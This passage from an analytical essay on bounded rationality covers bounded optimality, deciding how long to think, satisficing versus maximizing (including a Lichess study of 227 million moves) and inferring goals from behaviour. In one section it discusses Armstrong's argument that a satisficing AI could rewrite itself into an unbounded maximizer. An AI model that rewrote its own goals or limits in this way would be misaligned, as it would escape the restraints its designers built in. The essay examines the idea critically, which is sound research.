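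This is useful to designers, who can also combine such programs into larger ones. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program of this kind unless k were enormous, but the definition sets no limit on k, so it is a poor test of whether an agent does its best. They also give a version based on average results, which the chess program that takes 10^50 times too long would meet with a k of about 10^50.

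### Deciding how long to think

An agent that is still thinking has to decide whether to continue. The usual approach is to compare the time and other resources a further computation would use with the improvement it is expected to make. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* describes this as treating computations like any other actions and choosing them by their expected utility.

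Suppose an agent expects 6 from option A and 5 from option B. A further calculation would reveal B's actual value, which has a one in three chance of being 9 and a two in three chance of being 3. The agent would gain 3 by switching to B if the value is 9, and would otherwise stay with A and gain nothing. The calculation is therefore worth 1 on average, and the agent should make it if the time it takes would lose the agent less than 1. If B could never turn out to be worth more than 6, the calculation would have no value, however much the agent learned from it.

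The cost of information can change while the agent thinks. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) applies the stopping rule to AI agents that query external tools, and criticizes earlier models for treating this cost as fixed. In its model, the cost rises with network congestion and with the delay so far. If the calculation about B costs 0.8 on a quiet network and 1.2 on a busy one, the agent should make it only on the quiet network, even though it would learn the same thing on either.

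Working out that the calculation is worth 1 also takes time, so the agent should perhaps first consider whether to work that out. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, sets out this regress with the example of saving for retirement:

1. In the first problem, D₀, the options are amounts of money to save.
2. Choosing an amount takes thought, so D₁ adds the methods you could use to choose one.
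3. Choosing a method also takes thought, so D₂ adds ways of choosing a method.
4. The same reasoning leads to D₃, D₄ and so on without end.

If each problem describes the agent's situation better than the one before, it is unclear which problem the agent should solve. One response, which Thorstad attributes to Lipman, is to prove that the problems eventually converge to one that includes every option at every level. The best option in that final problem determines what to do at all the lower levels. Another response, from Mongin, is to prove that above some level, the rational choice always leads to the same act in the end. Thorstad objects that people don't face problems like these. Each level is much harder to solve than the last, and the benefit of adding another soon becomes small.

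Thorstad also objects to inferring that an act is rational because it results from rational deliberation. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. There is good evidence that people who make this mistake know they could be wrong, so the fault need not lie in how they monitor their own thinking. Thorstad prefers to assess acts and deliberation separately. This avoids the paradox in the economist Frank Knight's 1921 claim that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". If the two are assessed separately, it can be rational to use a quick method that leads to an irrational act.

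Bounded optimality avoids the regress by ranking whole programs, so a program's deliberation at every level counts toward its running time. If a program spends four seconds deciding how long to think, those four seconds are included. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly treats selecting computations and updating beliefs as work an agent must do within its budget.

This resolves the regress for an observer who wants to define the best program. A designer searching for that program still has to decide how long to search, and so does an agent trying to improve itself. In practice, adding one level of deliberation can be worthwhile. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an AI agent that reasons explicitly about which work to do next. Across three leading models and four benchmarks, the agent did better than the version without this step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.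 This result is not evidence that a second or third level would also be worthwhile.

### What counts as a limit

The definition of bounded optimality is exact, but someone has to specify the machine, the programs it can run, the environments and the utility function. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) accordingly treats judgments of bounded optimality as conditional on a particular assumption about what is good for the agent and a particular list of constraints.

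The choice of L_M matters most. Consider a chess program on a laptop that values knights at 6 instead of 3 and loses games because of it:

| What the observer holds fixed | What the program competes with | Does it do its best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | Every possible rule for choosing moves | No |
| The laptop and the clock | Every program the laptop can run, including Stockfish | No |
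| The laptop, the clock and the search method | The same program with other piece values | No, since valuing knights at 3 would win more points |
| The laptop, the clock and the whole program | Only itself | Yes |

By the last row's test, every agent does its best. If L_M contains a single program, that program has the highest value in L_M, however badly it plays. "It did the best it could, given how it thinks" is therefore true of any agent and gives no information about it. The standard can distinguish between agents only if at least one of them could have been running a better program.

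With people, it is harder to separate the machine from the program. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), described experiments in which people predicted the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O. Someone who always predicted X would be right 70 per cent of the time. Almost everyone looked for a pattern instead and predicted X about 70 per cent of the time, so they were right only 58 per cent of the time. A lack of computing power doesn't explain this, because always predicting X takes less effort than looking for patterns. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists, so a human brain can run the better program. The other subjects did the best they could only if the observer counts their training, or their habit of looking for patterns, among their limits.

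This freedom is a problem for explanations of human behaviour. *Resource-rational analysis* proposes to reverse-engineer the mind by assuming that it makes rational use of limited resources. If researchers can keep revising the assumed limits until the model fits the data, they can describe almost any behaviour as optimal. A good fit is more convincing if separate evidence supports the limits, such as a test of the subjects' memory before the experiment.

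The definition must also specify the environments. The best program for one-minute games may be far from the best for five-hour games, and an observer who counts only the games an agent won can make a bad program look optimal.

There may be no single correct place to draw the line between an agent's limits and its program, but a sensible choice usually depends on what somebody could change. An engineer who can rewrite the software but not replace the laptop should hold only the laptop fixed. A chess coach can change a pupil's habits but not his brain, so the coach can sensibly count the brain as a limit and the habits as part of the program. During a game, the pupil can't change what he has already learned, so for him that is also a limit.

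### Is this a motivational standard?

Bounded optimality excuses failures that result from a limited machine, but it still judges an agent by what it does rather than by what it is trying to do. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program doesn't have to represent it. They say that the agent's actions matter first, whether or not it thinks at all.

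The networks in their mail sorter only read postcodes. The designers worked out how much a correctly sorted letter was worth compared with a rejected one, and used this to choose the sequence of networks. If the post office decided that misdirected letters were ten times as costly, the machine would sort as before until somebody changed its program. It can be bounded-optimal without any motive to sort letters well. Icard's approach likewise lets the theorist choose the utilities, which could be an engineer's measure of how well valves and pumps handle stormwater.

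An agent can also be motivated to maximize without being bounded-optimal. The slow program from the deadline example might compare its options and always choose the one it expects to yield most. It would then be a maximizer by its own estimate, but it would not be the best program for a machine that could run the fast one instead.

A defender of the motivational reading could reply that in a varied environment, the best program will usually have to weigh outcomes. A table with a move for every possible chess game would never fit into 8 megabytes, so a good program for that machine has to work out its moves somehow. Many bounded-optimal programs therefore probably compare options, but the standard doesn't require it, and a compact network that proposes moves directly might do better.

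*General agents contain world models* (2025) claims that agents able to achieve many different goals must have a model of the world. It defines a bounded agent purely by competence, as one whose chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed proportion, for goals up to a certain depth. "Bounded" here refers to how often the agent fails, not its computing power, and the goal is an input from outside. Even if the paper's claim is right, a model of the world represents what would happen after each action, so an agent could use the same model to pursue opposite goals.

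Simon's contrast between substantive and procedural rationality comes closer to the distinction between outcomes and motivation. Substantive rationality depends only on whether behaviour suits the goal and the circumstances. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so an observer has to know how the agent reached its decision. Simon traced the first concept to economics and the second to psychology.

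The difference matters most when the best answer exists but takes too long to compute. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and a computer that checked 100 million a second would need 19 years. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about how to find good solutions efficiently. One could still describe the salesman as optimizing, by weighing more computing time against the chance of a shorter route and calculating the best time to stop. Simon accepted that this was formally possible, but he thought it obscured the change from describing the best solution to designing a workable procedure.

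A bounded-optimal program need not be procedurally rational in Simon's sense, because it might not deliberate. An observer could require deliberation too by limiting L_M to programs that compare options and choose the one with the highest expected value. The best of these programs would be the best maximizer, by motivation, that the machine could run. But a stored list of responses, which is not a maximizer in this sense, might do better on the same machine, for example by averaging 7.5 points when the program averages 7.2.

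## How does a limited maximizer differ from an agent that settles for good enough?

An agent that settles for good enough and a maximizer with limited knowledge can make the same choice and both miss the best option, so an observer who sees only the result can't tell them apart. Suppose a woman selling her house accepts an offer of $16,000. She may have decided beforehand that anything over $15,000 would do, or she may have calculated that waiting for a better offer was not worth the risk. In either case, she may have missed a buyer who would have paid $25,000.

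### Taking the first satisfactory option

The house sale comes from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where the seller has an aspiration level, the lowest price she regards as satisfactory. She considers offers as they arrive and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon soon began to call this satisficing. It saves effort because the agent only has to sort options into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon thought that chess players often choose moves this way, by looking for a line that leads to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's other replies. He tried it on two middlegame positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal lines, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

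Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can instead keep its standard and search more widely. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) add that a satisficer who happens to find something better can switch to it, and therefore often moves towards the maximum without aiming for it.

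A maximizer can use an acceptance price too. Suppose the seller has three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $17,000 or $19,000. On the third day she has to take whatever she is offered, which averages $16,000. On the second day she should refuse $12,000 and accept either higher offer, which gives her an average of about $17,333 if she reaches that day. On the first day she should accept only $19,000. Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house is not sold that day.

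To calculate these prices, the seller has to know how likely each offer is on every later day. Simon's satisficer starts with a high price and adjusts it after watching the offers, without calculating any probabilities. The results may differ very little. In the example, a satisficer who accepts anything over $15,000 before the last day gets $17,778 on average, only $111 less than the maximizer. If the offers are $17,000, $12,000 and $12,000, the satisficer gets $5,000 more.

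### Optimal and maximal options

An agent can also fail to choose the best option because there isn't one. Sen distinguished two things that people mean by the best choice:

- An option is optimal if the agent judges it at least as good as every other option.
- An option is maximal if the agent judges no other option better than it.

Suppose a man has three job offers. One pays £50,000 in a city he dislikes, one pays £40,000 in a city he loves, and one pays £38,000 in the city he dislikes. He can't say which of the first two is better, but he doesn't think they are equally good, because an extra £1,000 for the job in the city he loves would not make him prefer it. Neither job is optimal, since he doesn't judge either to be at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, but the £38,000 job is not, because the £50,000 job in the same city is better.

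Sen's example was Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat. If it can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving. Sen counts choosing a maximal option as maximizing. If an agent can rank every pair of options, the optimal and maximal options are the same.

This weaker definition still excludes some satisficers. Suppose the man wants at least £35,000, reads about all three jobs, and takes the one that pays £38,000 because he read about it first. He has chosen a job he judges worse than another, so he isn't maximizing even in Sen's sense. If he had stopped reading after that job, it would have been maximal among the jobs he had evaluated, though not among all three.

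Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, found that a limited maximizer and a satisficer can make exactly the same choices. He defines satisficing as choosing an option x from a menu A such that:

f(x) ≥ θ(A)

Here f(x) is the utility of option x, and θ(A) is the lowest utility the agent accepts from menu A. Maximizing is the special case in which θ(A) is the highest utility on the menu.

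In Tyson's example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Offered all four, the agent would accept any except the worst. When the worst is removed, it accepts only the best. A perfect maximizer would never do this, because removing an option it wouldn't choose can't make another option worse. A satisficer would do it if its threshold rose from 1 to 3. But an agent could also do it if it rejects any option it can tell is worse than another, and notices fewer differences on longer menus. With four options, it can tell only that the worst is worse than the rest. With three, it can also tell that the best is better than the other two. Although the formula for satisficing describes this agent's choices perfectly, it is a limited maximizer, because it chooses an option only if, as far as it can tell, no other option is better.

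### Satisficers that can rewrite themselves

Some discussions of AI treat satisficers as a safer alternative to maximizers, because a satisficer would stop once it had enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argued that this safety could disappear if the agent could rewrite itself. His satisficer is content when its expected utility reaches a target. For example, if its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, it is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten.

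Armstrong argued that expected utility is at least as high if a maximizer exists as it is if an otherwise identical satisficer exists, because the maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes takes another. He allowed an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. If a satisficer has a plan that would meet its target, turning itself into a maximizer would therefore meet the target too, and could be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

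*Satisficers want to become maximisers* shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but not that it would prefer to, since carrying out its original plan is also acceptable. A reader of the paper found a case where only becoming a maximizer is good enough. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, but gets 10 if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she would expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets it.

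Another reader objected that Sally could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, without rewriting herself. Armstrong agreed, and concluded that a satisficer of this kind would already behave as a maximizer. This is true of Sally only because her target equals the most that any strategy can yield. With a target of 8.5, she could have accepted the 9 paperclips without rewriting herself.

Several readers thought that Armstrong had defined satisficers badly. In their version, the agent gets no extra utility from paperclips beyond the ninth. Suppose it can either make 9 paperclips for certain or take a 1% chance of making 1,000. The gamble yields 10 paperclips on average, so it meets the target of Armstrong's satisficer. If only the first nine count, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.09 and the certain option has a utility of 9. Armstrong replied that the readers' agent was a maximizer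 with a bounded utility function, and both sides came to see the disagreement as one about words. Both versions differ somewhat from Simon's. One of his rules requires every possible outcome of an action to be satisfactory, so an agent following it would reject the gamble because the gamble could yield nothing.

In 2015 Armstrong argued that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined one that could meet its target by pressing a button to make a single paperclip. It could press the button, turn itself into a maximizer, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction before pressing it. All of these meet the target. Some readers asked why the agent would bother with fan fiction if it gained nothing. A preference for less effort would rule it out, but the definition of a satisficer doesn't include one, so somebody would have to add it.

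Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option narrows the choice, but to predict it, an observer must also know the order in which the agent examines its options. Simon admitted that nobody had a theory that predicted this order for a chess player with several forced mates. A bounded maximizer is somewhat easier to predict, because its estimates determine its choice once we know which options it has evaluated, unless several are tied for best.

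### When does a maximizer stop looking?

Readers of Armstrong's 2015 argument also disagreed about what a maximizer does. One quoted the former world chess champion Emanuel Lasker, who advised, "When you see a good move, look for a better one." This reader said that a maximizer stops when it has proved that it has found the best possible move, while a satisficer stops at a good one. Another replied that a maximizer acts as soon as further analysis is no longer worthwhile, since it would make no sense to spend five years finding the perfect way to load tomorrow's delivery trucks.

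The first reader accepted that this was a reasonable kind of maximizer, but only if the cost of analysis is part of its objective. He also thought proven optima made an agent easier to analyse, because one can often work out what the best solution must look like, but it is much harder to predict what an unfinished search will have found.

For an agent with limited time, only the second reader's rule is practical. A chess player can prove that a mate in two is best, but usually can't prove that an opening move is. If a maximizer had to wait for a proof before moving, it would run out of time and lose most of its games.

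The second rule also makes a limited maximizer look much more like a satisficer. If a satisficer has a fixed aspiration level, examines options one at a time and stops at the first satisfactory one, its choice has the highest estimate of any option it has evaluated, because all the earlier ones fell below that level. A limited maximizer also chooses the option with its highest estimate, so the two differ only in when they stop.

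Changing how much an agent loses by searching can reveal this difference. Suppose a player has found a move worth 0.60 points. Another minute of analysis has a one in ten chance of finding a move worth 0.70, so it adds 0.01 points on average. If using that minute would lose him 0.02 points later in the game, a maximizer plays the move he has. If he gets extra time and the loss falls to 0.005, he should keep looking. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.60 would play the move in both cases. The test is less clear if a smaller loss from searching also raises the satisficer's aspiration level, as Simon thought success in finding options would.

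As with the salesman planning his route, one could still describe the satisficer as maximizing a combination of results and saved effort. In this case, Simon objected that agents don't generally know how much effort it takes to find new options or how to weigh that effort against the payoff.

### A test on 227 million chess moves

Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, found a way to test stopping rules on real choices. They assumed that a player forms an estimate of a move's value, and that the estimate is less reliable when the move is harder to evaluate. They compared two ways of choosing:

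- A satisficer examines moves in a random order and plays the first whose estimated value exceeds his aspiration level. If none does, he plays the last move he examined.
- A maximizer selects at least two moves to consider, estimates the value of each, and plays the one with the highest estimate. He may overlook moves and misjudge the ones he considers.

The maximizer in this comparison is already limited. Maximizing and settling for good enough lead to opposite predictions when one of several winning moves becomes harder to evaluate.

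For example, suppose a player has three legal moves, all of which win, and each is really worth 10 on his own scale. At first all three are easy to evaluate, and his estimate for each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 9 and 11. By symmetry, he plays each a third of the time under either rule. Then one move becomes harder to evaluate, and his estimate for it can fall anywhere between 6 and 14.

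If he is a satisficer with an aspiration level of 9.2, he accepts an easy move 90 per cent of the time when he examines it, but the hard move only 60 per cent of the time. He is equally likely to examine the hard move first, second or third. The chance that he plays it is:

⅓ × (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 22.3 per cent

The last term covers the cases where he has rejected both easy moves and plays the hard one whatever he thinks of it.

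If he is a maximizer who considers all three moves, he plays the hard move whenever his estimate for it is above 11, which happens 3/8 of the time. The estimate falls between 9 and 11 another 1/4 of the time, and it is then the highest of the three in a third of cases. He therefore plays the hard move in 3/8 + 1/12, or 45.8 per cent, of cases.

| Selection rule | Chance of the hard move | Chance of each other move |
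|---|---|---|
| Either, while all three are easy | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Satisficing | 22.3% | 38.8% |
| Maximizing | 45.8% | 27.1% |

The maximizer plays the hard move more often because overestimates help that move beat the others, while underestimates can't reduce how often it is played below zero. For the satisficer, a large overestimate has no more effect than a small one, since both meet its threshold, but an underestimate can lead it to reject the move.

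To apply the test, Salant and Spenkuch needed positions where the true value of every move is known, so they used tablebases covering endgames with up to six pieces. They measured a move's difficulty by its depth, the number of moves to checkmate with best play, and its width, the number of replies available to the opponent.

They first checked that depth and width track difficulty, in an online experiment with 3,966 chess players in April 2023. Each player saw up to 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted, and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move won, drew or lost. Every correct answer earned a ticket in a raffle for gift certificates. The error rate rose by 9.0 percentage points with a one-standard-deviation increase in depth (about 14 moves), and by 2.0 points with the same increase in width (about five replies). Players never had to choose a move, so the experiment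 tested only how well they evaluate moves.

Salant and Spenkuch studied choices from rated games played on Lichess between 2013 and August 2020. They kept only positions with at least one winning and one non-winning move, and excluded each player's first thousand moves from winning endgames. This left about 227 million choices by some 237,000 experienced players, from a total of around 4.6 billion legal moves. The average position had 20.6 legal moves, of which 15.5 were winning.

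The players behaved like satisficers. When one winning move was harder to evaluate, they were less likely to play it and more likely to play another winning move. The chance that they played another winning move was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each additional move of depth. The effect had the same direction in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, in positions where every win took at least 50 moves, and in games that gave each player at least 25 minutes. Results from international tournaments were mostly similar.

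Salant and Spenkuch also tested the 61,337 players who had made at least a thousand choices in their data, and could reject maximizing at the 5 per cent significance level for more than 80 per cent of them.

A preference for quick wins could explain part of this. A mate in 40 is harder to evaluate than a mate in 5, but a player may also like it less, and then even a maximizer would switch to another winning move. Salant and Spenkuch therefore compared winning moves with the same depth (the number of moves to mate) but different width (the number of replies open to the opponent). The wider moves led to slightly shorter games, because a losing player with more options has more ways to go wrong. A preference for quick wins should have made the wider moves more popular, but players still tended to choose other winning moves.

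More seriously, the test assumes that difficulty makes estimates less reliable without lowering them on average. A cautious player might give a lower estimate to any move whose consequences he can't work out. In the example, suppose his estimates for the hard move run from 4 to 12 instead of from 6 to 14. A maximizer would then play it 20.8 per cent of the time and each of the others 39.6 per cent, almost the same as the satisficer's rates. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since a player who underrates hard winning moves will also make more errors about them. The results are strong evidence against the maximizer that Salant and Spenkuch modelled, but weaker evidence against maximizers in general.

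The players in the study could get the best result even if they were satisficing, because the first winning move a player finds is as good as any other unless he cares how long the game lasts. They chose a winning move about 94 per cent of the time. A maximizer who takes search time into account would also stop looking once he was sure that a move wins. Simon's chess player likewise plays a forced mate when he finds one, without checking for another.

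The study tested how players select moves, not whether they want to win. A player who wants above all to win may still take the first move that looks winning, because that leaves him more time for the rest of the game. He can therefore be a maximizer by motivation without using maximizing as his rule for selecting moves.

### Wanting the best and searching for it

In psychology, Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, also distinguish the goal of choosing the best option from the strategy of searching through many alternatives. They count someone as a maximizer in the full sense if he pursues that goal using that strategy. A person can have the goal without using the strategy, or use the strategy without having the goal. Someone who wants the best washing machine may buy the one a trusted reviewer recommends without looking at others. Someone who only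 wants a flat that meets his requirements may have to view fifty if his requirements are hard to meet.

The original Maximization Scale, which Schwartz and colleagues developed in 2002, combined several things into one score. Of its 13 statements, "I never settle for second best" concerns the goal, and one about flicking through television channels while watching a programme concerns the strategy. Another, about often finding it difficult to shop for a friend, concerns neither. Cheek and Schwartz reviewed 11 published measures of maximizing and found that they relied on quite different definitions. They argue that regret and difficulty in deciding are causes or results of maximizing and don't belong in its definition.

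Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, measured students' maximizing tendencies in the autumn of their final year and followed them through their job search. High scorers got starting salaries 20 per cent higher than low scorers did, or about $7,500 more. But they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search. Iyengar and colleagues attributed this to the students' greater reliance on outside sources of information and their preoccupation with the options they had or might have had. The maximizers were more likely to fantasise about jobs they hadn't applied for, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

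The study doesn't show that trying to get the best job caused either result, because the researchers didn't assign students to maximize or satisfice. Students with high scores may have differed in other ways that affected their pay or mood. The link between high scores and unhappiness could also depend on the scale used to measure maximizing. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, designed a measure of the tendency to look for the best option and found that it was not correlated with dissatisfaction with life.

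Whether the high scorers did better also depends on their objective. They came closer to the maximum than the satisficers did if their objective was salary, but they did worse if it was a job they would be happy with, even though they may have been trying harder to find one.

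## Can behaviour show whether an agent aimed at something and failed?

A graduate who is unhappy in a well-paid job may have wanted work he would enjoy and failed to find it, or he may have wanted the money and got it. These cases differ under the motivational standard, even though he ends up in the same job in both. A serious objection to this standard is that if ignorance, bad reasoning and lack of time can excuse any failure, any behaviour fits any goal. For example, a chess player who has lost a hundred games could have been trying to maximize his points, his losses or the number of times he moved a bishop.

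### A utility function for any behaviour

It is easy to construct a utility function that makes any agent a perfect maximizer. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far and a an action it could take next. Then:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the agent does after h, and 0 otherwise

When a thermostat set to 20 degrees measures 17, it turns the heating on. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the thermostat does and 0 to the alternative, it gets 1 every time. Under the same assignment, so does a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left whenever it hits a wall. Grace (2021) describes this construction for a creature that just twitches on the ground.

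This is a problem for the outcome standard too, because no other agent could get more of U than this one does. Shah used the construction to argue that an agent can maximize a utility function without having a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses a connection between goals and the consistency conditions decision theorists place on preferences.

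An observer can write U down only after finding out what the agent does, so U, unlike a real goal, can't be used to predict anything new. If a creature wanted to twitch as often as possible and was clever enough, it would move away from anything that might kill it. U gives a creature that merely twitches no reason to move, because moving has a utility of 0 unless the creature would have moved anyway.

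### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

It might seem that U is just a bad choice of goal and that enough observation would reveal the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it would not. They describe an agent with three components:

- R, the reward function, gives a number to every action in every state. This is the agent's goal.
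- p, the planner, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias.
- π is the policy that results, so p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the agent's policy, π, though Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows all of it, including what the agent would do in states it has never reached. Even so, every reward function is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π. The observer can therefore learn from behaviour only which combinations of reward function and planner are possible.

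Suppose a losing chess player has two moves. He can take a pawn, which puts him one point ahead in material, but his opponent then takes his queen and leaves him eight points behind. Or he can make a quiet move that keeps the material level. He takes the pawn. All of these pairs produce that choice:

| Planner | Goal | Value of taking | Value of quiet move | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one half-move ahead, picks the highest | Material | +1 | 0 | A weak player trying to win |
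| Looks two half-moves ahead, picks the highest | Minus material | +8 | 0 | A better player trying to lose |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the pawn | 1 | 0 | A perfect maximizer of making this move |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the pawn | −1 | 0 | A perfect failure at avoiding this move |
| Always takes the pawn | 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | No goal at all |
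| Looks one half-move ahead, picks the lowest | Minus material | −1 | 0 | A player who wants to lose and plans backwards |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the third, fourth and fifth pairs degenerate, because anyone can build them from the policy without learning anything about the agent. The last pair is the first with both signs reversed, which always leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as minimizing losses is the same as maximizing the negative of losses.

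All compatible pairs predict the same moves, so an observer who only wants to predict the player can use any of them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this purpose, which was Dennett's, from finding out what people want in order to give it to them. For the second purpose the choice of pair matters, because a coach who accepts the first pair will warn the player about his queen, while a coach who accepts the last will help him lose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that if a helper knows nothing about the goal, then whatever it does, there is some possible goal for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

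### Does the simplest explanation win?

Occam's razor favours the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, and suppose its program has 1,000 bits.
2. Applying its planner to its goal produces the policy. The instruction to do this might add 20 bits.
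3. Building a degenerate pair from the policy takes another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does". This might add 30 bits.
4. Every degenerate pair therefore has a program of at most about 1,050 bits, so it is among the simplest pairs.

Reversing both the player's goal and the way the player plans also adds only a few bits to the description, so simplicity barely separates a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose but chooses the moves least likely to lose.

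Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the pair most people would find reasonable is well above the minimum complexity, because it has to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. They label this step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Their reasons show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but their claim requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If the player's brain compares moves by how likely they are to win, the shortest program may do the same. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer.

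A small difference in length could be decisive. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as in Legg and Hutter's weights, a pair that is 10 bits longer than another is about 1,000 times less likely. But switching programming languages could change the lengths by more than 10 bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that there is no agreed way to choose one. The right pair may be simpler, but we can't rely on the size of the difference in length.

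They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about goals or planners that observation can't provide. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is acting irrationally.

### Measuring the limits separately

One such assumption is that an agent has the same limits in different tasks. An observer can then measure a player's limits outside his games. For example, the observer could show him positions like the one above, ask whether taking the pawn loses the queen, and pay him for each correct answer. If he misses the danger as often as in his games, weakness is enough to explain his losses. If he nearly always sees it in the test but keeps losing his queen this way in games, he is probably losing on purpose.

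The test also assumes that the player wants the money. Someone who has taken a bribe to lose might give wrong answers to hide the bribe. The observer is therefore inferring the player's limits by assuming he has another goal, though it is usually safer to assume that someone wants prize money than that he wants to win a particular game.

### Charging for each limit

Another approach lets an explanation include any limit on the agent, but counts each limit against the explanation. A 2022 post on LessWrong began with the problem that a goal alone explains unsuccessful agents badly. If a chess player loses more often than he wins, "he is trying to lose" can predict his results better than "he is trying to win". Similarly, the theory that a wasp wants to end up in a trap full of sugar water predicts its behaviour better than the theory that it wants sugar.

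The post's solution is to start with a perfectly rational agent and add departures from it, such as false beliefs, limited knowledge or imperfect reasoning. Each departure makes the explanation more complex. One explanation of the wasp's behaviour is that it wants food for its nest and overestimates its chance of escaping the trap. This explanation adds one mistake and also accounts for the wasp's visits to flowers.

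For the losing player, such a penalty could be measured in bits. If a position has about 30 legal moves, a goal that simply lists his moves takes 4.9 bits per move. Suppose that describing a player who wants to win, looks two half-moves ahead and counts material takes 60 bits. If this description narrows each choice to three equally likely moves, specifying the one he played takes another 1.6 bits per move.

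| Moves observed | Goal that lists his moves | Weak player trying to win |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 bits | 76 bits |
| 40 | 196 bits | 123 bits |
| 400 | 1,963 bits | 694 bits |

The list is the shorter explanation for the first 18 moves, but after that the weak-player explanation is shorter. A trivial goal can therefore look like a good explanation until the record gets long.

The penalty for description length doesn't rule out a subtler trivial goal, which gives a reward of 1 for whatever a weak player trying to win would do. Describing this goal takes only a few more bits than describing the weak player. But it is hardly a rival explanation, because specifying which moves earn the reward requires describing an attempt to win.

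It can also be unclear whether to explain behaviour by adding a limit on the agent or by changing its goal. The post gives the example of an imaginary chess program called Shallow Green, which treats its two knights as different pieces. It has stored a winning method for a certain endgame, but it doesn't recognise the position if it has the "wrong" knight, and may lose. One could say that it wants to win at chess but has a mistaken picture of the board, or that it is an expert at a slightly different game in which it matters which knight is which. According to a conjecture in the post, any one part of an explanation can be made to fit all possible behaviour if it is complicated enough, even when the other parts are as simple as possible. If this is right, a penalty for complexity works only if it applies to every part. Exempting perfect rationality from the penalty is also an assumption,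 since it favours explanations in which agents reason well.

### Inferring goals from failed plans

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that infers goals from plans, including failed ones. It assumes that an agent works like this:

1. The agent has a goal, such as picking up a blue gem in a maze.
2. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before acting.
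3. It searches for a plan, usually examining the states that look closest to the goal first. If the budget runs out, it settles for a partial plan that leads somewhere promising.
4. It carries out the plan. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again.

The program checks many combinations of goal and partial plan against each new observation, and gives more weight to those that match. In one of its mazes, each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent trying to get the blue gem uses its only key on the nearest door before collecting the two more it needed, and can no longer reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

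An example shows why the budget matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want the blue gem or the red one, and equally likely to have a large budget or a small one. If it wants the blue gem, it wastes its key on the nearest door 60 per cent of the time with a small budget, and never with a large one. If it wants the red gem, it does this 5 per cent of the time. After seeing it waste the key, the probability that it wants the blue gem is:

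(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.05) = 86 per cent

An observer who assumed that agents always plan perfectly would have ruled out the blue gem, because an agent with a large budget never makes this mistake.

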